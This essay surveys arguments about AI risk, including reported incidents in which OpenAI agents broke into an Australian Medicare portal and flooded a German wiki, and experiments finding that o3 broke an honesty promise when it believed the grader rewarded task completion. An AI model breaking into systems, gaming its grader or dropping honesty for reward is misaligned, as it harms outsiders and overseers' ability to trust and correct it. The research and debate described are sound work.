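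Scale is a better reason, because a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen many times in use. If one run in 100 million goes badly wrong, a company that tests its agent 10,000 times will almost certainly see no serious failures, but two billion runs will produce about 20. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI had to search through billions of runs in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. A single flaw can also affect every user of a model at once, although the developer can repair every copy at once too.

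The hardest problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view may be that AI is difficult to understand from the inside. Flying became safe partly because investigators traced crashes to faulty parts or procedures, which airlines everywhere then changed. Developers can often reconstruct what an AI agent did, but they may not know why it did it. If they train it not to repeat the action, they can't be sure whether they have removed the cause or only one of its effects.

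Gradual deployment doesn't prevent all accidents either. The agent that broke into the Medicare site harmed an outsider even though OpenAI had never released it. A company can be very careful about what it releases and still cause accidents if the systems it is training or testing can reach the internet.

Liability and regulation also depend on somebody reporting the problem. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency took a day and a half to notice the email, which had gone to an inbox for tips from the public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

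Reporting rules are weakest for near misses. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a European code that requires AI companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Neither deadline clearly covers the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with their own posts, because it caused no measurable harm. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events either. OpenAI agreed, in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such events and said it was working on one.

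Airlines and regulators collect reports of near misses so they can fix problems before anyone dies. If AI is a normal technology, it presumably needs a similar reporting system. So Narayanan and Kapoor's view supports some new rules, although people often take it as a reason to relax.

### The rogue-system argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case that AI will turn on its makers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument, and most others like it, can be divided into four claims:

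1. AI systems will pursue long-range aims.
2. Those aims will differ from ours.
3. The systems could prevail in a conflict with people.
4. People will not correct them in time.

The argument depends on all four claims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated probabilities for a similar chain of claims. Each claim can be true to some degree, and the evidence often supports a weaker version than the argument requires.

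### Whether AI systems will pursue long-range aims

A long-range aim concerns what happens after the current task is over. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but only to win the current game. An AI system with only short-range aims might cheat or break into a website to finish its work, but it would have no reason to spend years preparing to take power.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to do difficult tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. A system succeeds at a long project by persisting and finding ways around obstacles, so training that rewards success will strengthen those habits. The commercial pressure that Toner described adds to this, since an agent that runs a business has to work toward next year's results.

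Højmark and Newman (2026) describe some direct evidence in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They noticed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in future. They had not tried to produce this reasoning, and nothing in the test environments mentioned training. A model would need to reason this way to protect its aims from its developers.

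The best objection is that long tasks require planning but no concern for what happens afterwards. The developer can give an agent a month-long job and then end its involvement. LeCun's argument that nobody would build in a desire to dominate also applies here, though Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training could produce one without anyone building it in. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the aims it was protecting matched what its developers intended. The finding therefore supports the claim that models can look beyond the present task, but it doesn't show whether their aims will be bad when they do.

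### Whether their aims will differ from ours

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the comparison with evolution that Ngo recorded in 2019. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that a model may likewise behave well during training, then pursue something else once it has more options.

OpenAI found evidence on the other side when it trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved broadly on dozens of tests of good behaviour. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted when testers put the models under pressure. If good behaviour generalises this well, the aims models acquire may be close to the intended ones.

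But a model can do well on such tests for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader, usually an automated program, scores the attempts. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second of these reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching what the model does.

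The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted but never how an AI had behaved, so the model could not imitate an example. If each copy then follows the grader's supposed preference, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

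An earlier version of the experiment, with only one authority at a time, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Using two authorities with conflicting preferences solved this problem. The researchers then tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

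They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more in conflicts with users or developers. The results changed comparatively little in conflicts between two other authorities, which suggests that training made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular.

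In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

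The later version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards task completion as it had before reading any documents, so those documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that honesty would be rewarded did change its behaviour, so its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the documents shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

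These results have limits. The versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release, and the tests mostly concerned computer code. The sets of documents might also have differed in some way, besides the preferences they described, that favoured the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker, and the effect may depend on the amount or kind of training.

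The experiment mainly provides evidence about whether a model's aims will differ from its developers'. It provides almost no evidence about whether those aims will be long-range. A model might seek a high score for its own sake, or to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later, and the researchers' measure deliberately doesn't distinguish between these. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether such a model could overpower anyone.

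### Why some traits spread in training

Biologists use a simple equation for how a trait spreads through a population, and it also helps to explain how habits spread through a model's behaviour. If *p* is the share of the model's attempts that show a trait, then

change in *p* = *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

where *k* depends on how fast the model learns. A trait that raises the score becomes more common. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because training has few examples to reward. A trait that appears in 1 percent of attempts at first spreads about 25 times more slowly than an equally useful one that appears in half.

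Developers can already make some use of this idea. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions based on how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual improvements in reward had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. The team used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, including unnecessary formatting, though an aim that a model hides would be harder to measure.

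*Physics of RL* applies the same kind of equation to reward-seeking. In its simplified model, an AI system can either learn a separate skill for each kind of task or reason about what the grader will reward. Each skill helps little with other kinds of task, while reasoning about the grader may help with all of them. The separate skills may dominate when there are only a few kinds of task. As the variety increases, the system gets more practice at reasoning about the grader, and that strategy can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

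The result depends on assuming that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. One reader objected that if such reasoning works only when the model already has the skills for each task, training might improve those skills instead. The post also concedes that a reward-seeker might behave well outside training, for instance by working out what a good grader would reward there and doing it.

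On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several models and training methods. The theory predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

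This prediction is awkward for developers, who often make training more varied to keep models from learning narrow tricks. The work bears on why a model's aims might differ from the intended ones, but it doesn't show that the resulting aims would be long-range or dangerous. A reliable theory of how bad traits spread would also help developers stop them.

There is good evidence that training can give models aims that differ somewhat from what their developers intended, but this alone doesn't show that AI systems will go rogue. A model that aims for high scores will do its work poorly, but it threatens humanity only if it would seize control of the scoring rather than earn high scores by doing its tasks. No experiment so far has shown that a model would pursue such a plan in the real world.

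### Whether they could prevail

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict who will win a contest without predicting how. For example, people know that a top chess program will beat an amateur even though they can't say which moves it will make. Similarly, they say, a machine far more intelligent than people would find weaknesses in computers, institutions and human psychology that nobody had thought to protect. It could also run many copies of itself, none of which would need sleep.

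The 2026 incidents show that agents can get into real organisations' systems without help. The wiki posts suggest that agents can communicate through channels nobody gave them for that purpose, which they would need to do to act together.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence is different from power, the ability to change the world. An AI system's power depends on the money, equipment and authority that people give it. They also doubt that superhuman skill is possible in every field that matters for a takeover, because politics and war depend less on calculation than chess does, and more on chance and on information that nobody has. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

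The break-ins are only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. The Medicare agent found a security flaw in a statistics website, which takes far less ability than defeating an army. According to the OECD entry, no agent in the breaches it describes left OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI could still switch the agents off. But if firms and governments hand their most important work to AI, as in Tegmark's story, a system would need fewer remarkable abilities to prevail. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance therefore depends partly on people choosing to keep control.

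### Whether people will correct them in time

Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive problem is that researchers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and must then rely on those methods with a system that could. Engineers who launch a space probe have a similar problem because they can't bring it back for repairs, and probes often fail even though their makers understand them far better than anyone understands an AI system. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom LeCun has publicly opposed, goes further and doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence at all.

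Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, accepts that the problem is real but thinks it may be solvable. He would first make sure that an AI system follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue, and that it isn't just pretending to. Researchers would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they had good reason to trust it in dangerous ones. The reward-seeking experiments matter here because a model that does what it thinks the grader wants will pass the first stage whether or not it would behave well later.

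Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on another approach, called debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and each earns its reward by winning. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that a judge could supervise work too difficult to check alone. In 2025 Irving and three colleagues set out what a safety argument based on debate would have to show:

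- The system has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate makes it mostly honest.
- It doesn't become much less honest once people start using it.
- People use it only where occasional errors are tolerable.

They presented this as a sketch with unsolved research problems. It describes how correction might work with systems smarter than their judges, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on institutions. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in minor work long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. A system that misinterprets its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail in many smaller ways first, and people would fix it or stop using it. The Medicare breach gives their argument some support. OpenAI eventually found it, Australia set up a taskforce and a review, and the government now has a stronger case for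 the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

The same breach also shows how slow correction can be. OpenAI took almost two months to record a break-in by an agent that had apparently done little to hide. Monitoring may also become harder, since Fortune reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than before. But researchers can sometimes monitor a model's internal activity instead. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which such monitoring found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the model hadn't written about one.

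The two sides disagree most about whether minor failures will keep giving warning of major ones. A system that misunderstands people will probably make mistakes while it is still weak, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a system that understands its overseers well and has different aims would have a reason to behave perfectly in minor work to earn their trust. The incidents of 2026 can't settle which kind of system to expect, because any agents that successfully hid what they did would not have been caught.

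## Telling facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values apart

People disagree about whether minor failures will keep giving warning of major ones. This disagreement is about causes, so an experiment on how well models can hide their aims might help resolve it more than a longer list of incidents would.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) divides an argument's premises, the claims that support its conclusion, into five types. The table applies these types to an invented dispute over whether hospitals should let AI agents change patients' prescriptions.

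| Type | Form | Example | How to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | X is or was the case. | Some hospitals already allow it. | Collect data. |
| Forecast | X will happen. | Most hospitals will allow it by 2030. | Agree on a date and a measure, wait, and score the predictions. |
| Cause | X leads to Y. | A pharmacist's check prevents most harmful errors. | Run an experiment, or compare hospitals with and without the check. |
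| Definition | X means Y. | An agent that exceeds a dosage limit has "gone rogue". | Translate, by having each side say what it means without the disputed word. |
| Value | X is good or bad. | Patients' privacy matters more than faster treatment. | Negotiate, or find a plan that both sides accept for different reasons. |

Applying the wrong remedy to a disagreement wastes effort. More statistics about prescriptions will not bring people who rank privacy and speed differently much closer together. They might still strike a bargain, or one side might argue for its proposal in terms of what the other cares about, which psychologists call moral reframing. If two sides disagree only about the meaning of "rogue", they may find that they expect exactly the same behaviour from the agent.

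Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to settle a disagreement about a forecast of disaster, and nobody could check a correct forecast of human extinction afterwards. People who disagree about such a forecast have to find earlier events on which their predictions also differ, or examine the causal claims behind it.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know which types of premise divide people who argue about AI. They used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. On the podcast, Fridman, a computer scientist, interviews guests for two or three hours at a time.

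Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two results with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, with a median of about five premises per argument.

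For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the argument needed but the speaker had not stated. Guests left about 10 percent of their factual premises unstated, compared with 42.5 percent of their value premises and 39.7 percent of their definitions, perhaps because they thought the values and definitions were obvious.

The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists on three topics, including pairs who had never met. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions gave 9,182 pairs, excluding pairs from the same speaker. The researchers used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. If so, they did not count the pair as a disagreement.

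By this test, 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, as did 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on AI companionship (chatbots as friends or partners). In the other 74 percent of companionship pairs, the apparent opponents could both be right. For example, one might think that chatbots comfort lonely people, while the other thinks that some companies will design them to be addictive.

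Next, the models identified the premises on which each contradictory pair disagreed, and separated root disagreements from those that depended on them. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will soon replace most programmers, and also about whether universities should train fewer of them. If agreeing on the first question would settle the second, the first is the root. A pair can have several roots. On existential risk, the models found 19,499 disagreements over premises, of which 12,761 were roots.

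A raw count of roots would be misleading, because some types of premise are much more common than others. If 30 percent of the premises in two arguments are causal, and disagreements fall on premises at random, then about 30 percent of the disagreements will be over causal premises. The researchers used this expected share as a baseline, which the table shows in brackets.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
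|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Definitions account for most of the remainder. The companionship figure for values counts every disagreement, including those that depend on a root.

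On existential risk, causes and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots. Forecasts matter even more in the argument about jobs, where optimists expect new work to replace the old, as it has before, and pessimists think AI breaks that pattern because it can do mental work. Companionship is the only topic where values and definitions exceed their baselines, since people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can be real. That result, which comes from 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, is not statistically significant, and the true share of values could be anywhere from 5 points below the baseline to 21 points above it.

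The type of a disagreement affects whether research can help resolve it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. These are causal questions, so research could narrow the disagreement. They also disagree about values, which economists can't settle for them. They differ on whether the change is desirable overall, and whether something that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms.

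The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepts the measurements of reduced loneliness from Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good she set out to measure. Their disagreement is not about causes, so another trial with the same measure would not resolve it.

### How far to trust the percentages

Speakers who want to persuade tend to pick facts that their listeners already accept, so factual premises should attract fewer disputes than their number suggests. This makes the shortage of factual disagreements less surprising. The differences between the three topics are better evidence, because speakers presumably choose facts this way on all of them.

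Fridman's guests are also an unusual group. Many are scientists or technologists, and Fridman likes to ask how things work, which probably draws out causal claims. Trade unionists, clergy or voters might disagree more about values. The interviews also span eight years, so the models could pair an optimist from 2019 with a pessimist from 2025. Some of these disagreements may have since disappeared because the optimists changed their minds.

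The study covers only the reasons people give. A guest who is optimistic because of a large investment in AI, or a dislike of regulation, is unlikely to offer that as a premise. Koçak and colleagues respond to the worry about hidden values by saying that their models recover unstated premises, and that a months-long collaboration between opposing experts reached a similar conclusion. Recovering unstated premises reveals a value that the argument depends on, but not one that explains why somebody finds weak evidence convincing.

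Values may also matter more once people argue about policy. Someone can predict a disaster without saying what would be worth giving up to prevent it, but can't recommend a law without addressing that question. Half of the root disagreements between Altman and Dalio are about values, and Dalio is the one who concludes that a plan is needed.

The study also used models as judges. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is reassuring about the extraction, although the researchers had revised the models' instructions after an earlier check on the same 30 summaries. The check did not cover the later steps that produced the percentages, in which the models decided where two speakers clash, what type of clash it is, and whether it is a root.

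### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One worked example shows what these decisions involve. It compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who were guests on separate episodes.

The models first wrote down LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions. LeCun's is that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy's is that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. The models classified these conclusions as incompatible.

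The models then listed the premises. LeCun expects systems as smart as a cat before any as smart as a person, which would let engineers add safeguards along the way. He also expects many groups to be building AI at once, so the good systems can fight any that go rogue. He repeats the comparison with turbojets from the interview before the Munk debate. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would need the most complex software ever written, and that this software would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

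Comparing the two lists gave seven clashes:

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive gradually. | AI will keep improving, start to modify itself and deal with malicious people. | Forecast | Yes |
| Good AI systems can stop rogue ones. | An existential disaster leaves no second chance. | Cause | Yes |
| People have always found countermeasures to new technology. | With existential risks, unlike cybersecurity, people can't recover from a mistake. | Present fact | Yes |
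| Engineers can add safeguards at each stage. | Permanent safety needs software that never has a bug. | Cause | Depends on gradual arrival |
| Engineers can build in rules such as "obey humans". | No method of checking can make such a rule certain to hold. | Present fact | Depends on gradual arrival |
| Better AI is more controllable. | A system that modifies itself can store code elsewhere and escape any guarantee. | Cause | Depends on gradual arrival |
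| AI will become safer as turbojets did. | Permanent safety is like perpetual motion. | Cause | Depends on gradual arrival |

To find the root disagreements, Koçak and colleagues used models to check whether each one would disappear if the speakers settled another. They conclude that the whole quarrel comes down to three questions that people could research. They don't consider it a clash of values, because both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

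The list of disagreements is useful, but the classification is open to challenge in three places. In two of the root disagreements, LeCun disputes the same premise, that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. If he accepted it, both would end, so they look like one root disagreement.

It is also doubtful that so much depends on whether superintelligence arrives gradually. Yampolskiy could accept that it will take fifty years and still say that no amount of time will produce software without a single bug. In that case, the dispute over bugs is a separate, fundamental disagreement, and evidence that settled the forecast wouldn't settle the argument.

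The third problem is that the conclusions don't necessarily conflict. LeCun says that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety forever. The risks of turbojets are manageable, although nobody guarantees that one will never fail. Someone could likewise believe that the danger from AI is small and that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee, which suggests that the two men are partly using different definitions of "safe". If they agreed on a definition, they might find that they also disagree about values, since two people who both abhor extinction can differ over how small a chance of it they would accept.

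Some of LeCun's premises have no counterpart in Yampolskiy's argument. For example, LeCun claims that a chatbot gives someone trying to make biological weapons little beyond what search engines and libraries offer. The laboratory trials with novices test that claim directly. Evidence against it could weaken LeCun's conclusion about catastrophic risk without affecting any of the seven clashes with Yampolskiy.

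The researchers also had the models group everyone's arguments by the mechanism they describe. Among pessimists on existential risk, the most common mechanism is a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that have no place for people, which appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. Ten optimists reply that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term. In six arguments, optimists say that AI lacks the drives to do such harm because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. Rapid progress in AI undermines the first reply but not the second, as it did with Mitchell and LeCun in Toronto.

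### Pinker against Alexander

People can apply the same method by hand, as an argument from 2026 shows. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggesting that people bet on verifiable predictions instead. The confusion after the Munk debate supports Pinker's view of such debates.

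Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). The answer is partly personal, since Alexander considers Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins summarised the exchange in a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). According to Robbins, both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

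Some of the argument goes back to 2022, when Pinker debated Scott Aaronson. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* includes readers' objections to what Pinker said about machines' motives.

Five of the disputed points are these:

| Question | Pinker | Alexander | Type | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is intelligence a single quantity? | Doom scenarios wrongly treat it as "a quantity of power". | "GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3." | Definition, with a present fact behind it | Name the abilities that matter and measure whether they rise together. |
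| Will AI progress continue past the human level? | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" (2023). | There is "no compelling argument" for a limit at any particular point. | Forecast | Write down dated predictions and score them. |
| How far does a lack of observations limit intelligence? | Knowledge of the world comes "only by observation and experimentation". | The case for concern "requires nothing more complicated" than machines that surpass us. | Cause | Give weaker and stronger models the same data and compare what they discover. |
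| Will AI acquire dangerous aims? | People imagine that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination" (2022). | A machine can have goals that its builders did not intend. | Cause | Run experiments on the aims that training produces. |
| Should we worry about AI suffering? | The concern is "depraved". | There is a "pain vector" inside the machine. | Value, mixed with definition and fact | Study what such signals do, then negotiate over what remains. |

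**Intelligence.** Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that abilities still tend to go together. Pinker himself has written that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

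Both can be right, since abilities may rise together from one generation of models to the next while each model remains better at some tasks than others, as OpenAI's agents are at research tasks. The risk depends partly on whether the abilities an AI system would need in a conflict with people, such as deception and planning, rise along with the rest. Developers can test this without settling on a definition of intelligence.

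**Progress.** This is the easiest of the five to score, and Pinker has done badly so far. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 overcame them. Pinker's 2023 doubt about exponential improvement is harder to score because he named no measure, but METR's measurements of software tasks do show exponential growth.

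Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, so he and Pinker disagree only about where. They could test this fairly if Pinker listed tasks he expects the next two generations of models to fail.

Forecasts need care even when they have dates. In the November reply, Pinker points out that 2027 was about six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had called it the most likely year. Yet in the passage he quotes from the scenario, the machines kill humanity in mid-2030. Human survival through the end of 2027 won't count against this part of the scenario, though slow progress in AI by then would.

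The best evidence for Alexander's view of general progress, such as the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, doesn't help much in judging how far the need for observation limits AI. Mathematicians can check a proof without observing anything, but a machine would have to find out how the world behaves to cure a disease or build a weapon. If stronger models could learn far more from the same experimental results, the limit Pinker describes would constrain them less. Erdil and Kokotajlo have a similar disagreement about how fast AI could improve with a fixed supply of real-world data.

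The two sides have been arguing about different reasons an AI might seek power. Pinker denies that machines will inherit the instincts of a dominant male animal. The readers who objected had in mind the same argument as Bengio, that power helps with almost any goal, so a machine could seek it even without such an instinct. An experiment that found no drive to dominate would support Pinker but wouldn't address his critics' argument. A better experiment would give models an ordinary goal that more control would help them achieve, and test whether they seek more control than their instructions allow.

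Robbins reports that Pinker sees AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people supply as a safeguard even if AI acquires bad aims, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Both could agree that the reliance protects us for as long as it lasts. They would still disagree about a forecast, namely whether people will hand over control. Anyone can begin to check it by tracking how many power stations and chip factories still need human workers.

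**Suffering.** Research may show what the "pain vector" does inside a model and whether it affects behaviour as pain does in animals. It can't show whether a machine without feelings could have the same pattern, or how much weight people should give to a being that might be suffering. Settling whether models suffer would probably not change either man's estimate of extinction risk.

The dispute over numbers fits the five types less well. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether anyone can know enough to give a probability. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of Fridman's guests, takes Pinker's side more harshly, arguing that claims of existential risk are religious speculation because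 nobody can test them.

When the models in the podcast study proposed labels outside the five types, Koçak and colleagues' rule was to count disputes over whether a probability estimate is good grounds for belief as disputes about values. They acknowledge that their scheme does not properly separate such disputes from ordinary ones. The label makes these disputes seem harder to resolve than they are. Nobody can score Alexander's estimate of extinction, which has no date, but people can check whether forecasters who give precise odds on nearer events do better than those who refuse to. A good record on events two years away would still be weak support for an estimate of extinction.

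## Whether people divide by question or by camp

Separating the AI debate into questions is most useful if people can change one answer without changing the others. If a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to the rest, people aren't treating the questions separately, even though they are logically separate. In that case, another laboratory trial with novices would change few minds about misuse, because most people would judge it by whether it helped their side.

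Answers can also go together for good reasons. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly will probably also expect it to produce small economic gains, give terrorists little help and not take over. These expectations all depend on one forecast, so evidence of faster progress should change them all. Researchers can't use a single survey to distinguish this person from a loyal member of a camp, who might give the same answers but keep them even after the forecast had failed.

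### Two clusters of experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found signs of two camps among 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme as Field. People who already cared about AI safety may also have been more likely to answer.

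The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked at which answers went together. One view is that AI is a "controllable tool" that will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the danger. The other is that AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control, so researchers should worry about catastrophe. Whether people want AGI also fits this split. Those who would like it soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never want it rated it 1.8.

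| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
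| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly. | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about. | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The first figure is 78 percent in the paper's abstract. The safety researchers differ greatly from everyone else, but there are very few of them. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents seven people.

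The two views also overlap more than their names suggest. Field assigns the first statement to the "agent" view and the second to the "tool" view, but 77 percent of the experts agreed with the first and 43 percent with the second. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think that people exaggerate the danger but that researchers should still work on it, which is a sensible position.

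Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some links were stronger, but at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Correlated answers also don't prove that people form two groups, because the same correlations could appear if most experts were somewhere in the middle.

Most of the linked statements are about rogue systems. A machine without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so anyone who accepts the "tool" statement has good grounds to accept the one about the off switch. Field didn't ask about terrorists, hackers, biased software or economic growth, so the survey can't show whether someone's view of rogue systems predicts their view of misuse. The statement about AI welfare comes from a different part of the debate, and answers to it had little connection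 with the rest.

A better test would be to ask the same people about benefits, misuse, accidents and rogue systems, and tell them all to assume the same level of AI capability. If their answers were still correlated, their forecasts of capability could not be the reason, and loyalty to a camp or general outlook would become more likely explanations.

### How far unfamiliarity explains the split

Field suspects that many sceptics have never come across the arguments they appear to reject. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for Bengio's point that survival and power help with almost any goal. Only 21 percent of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or heard only the name. The abstract understates their familiarity by saying that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term.

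The experts who knew more were somewhat more worried. Field also asked whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who did, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

This modestly supports Field's explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. And some experts knew the idea but not the term. Since 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and 63 percent were unfamiliar with the term, at least 14 percent must have been in both groups.

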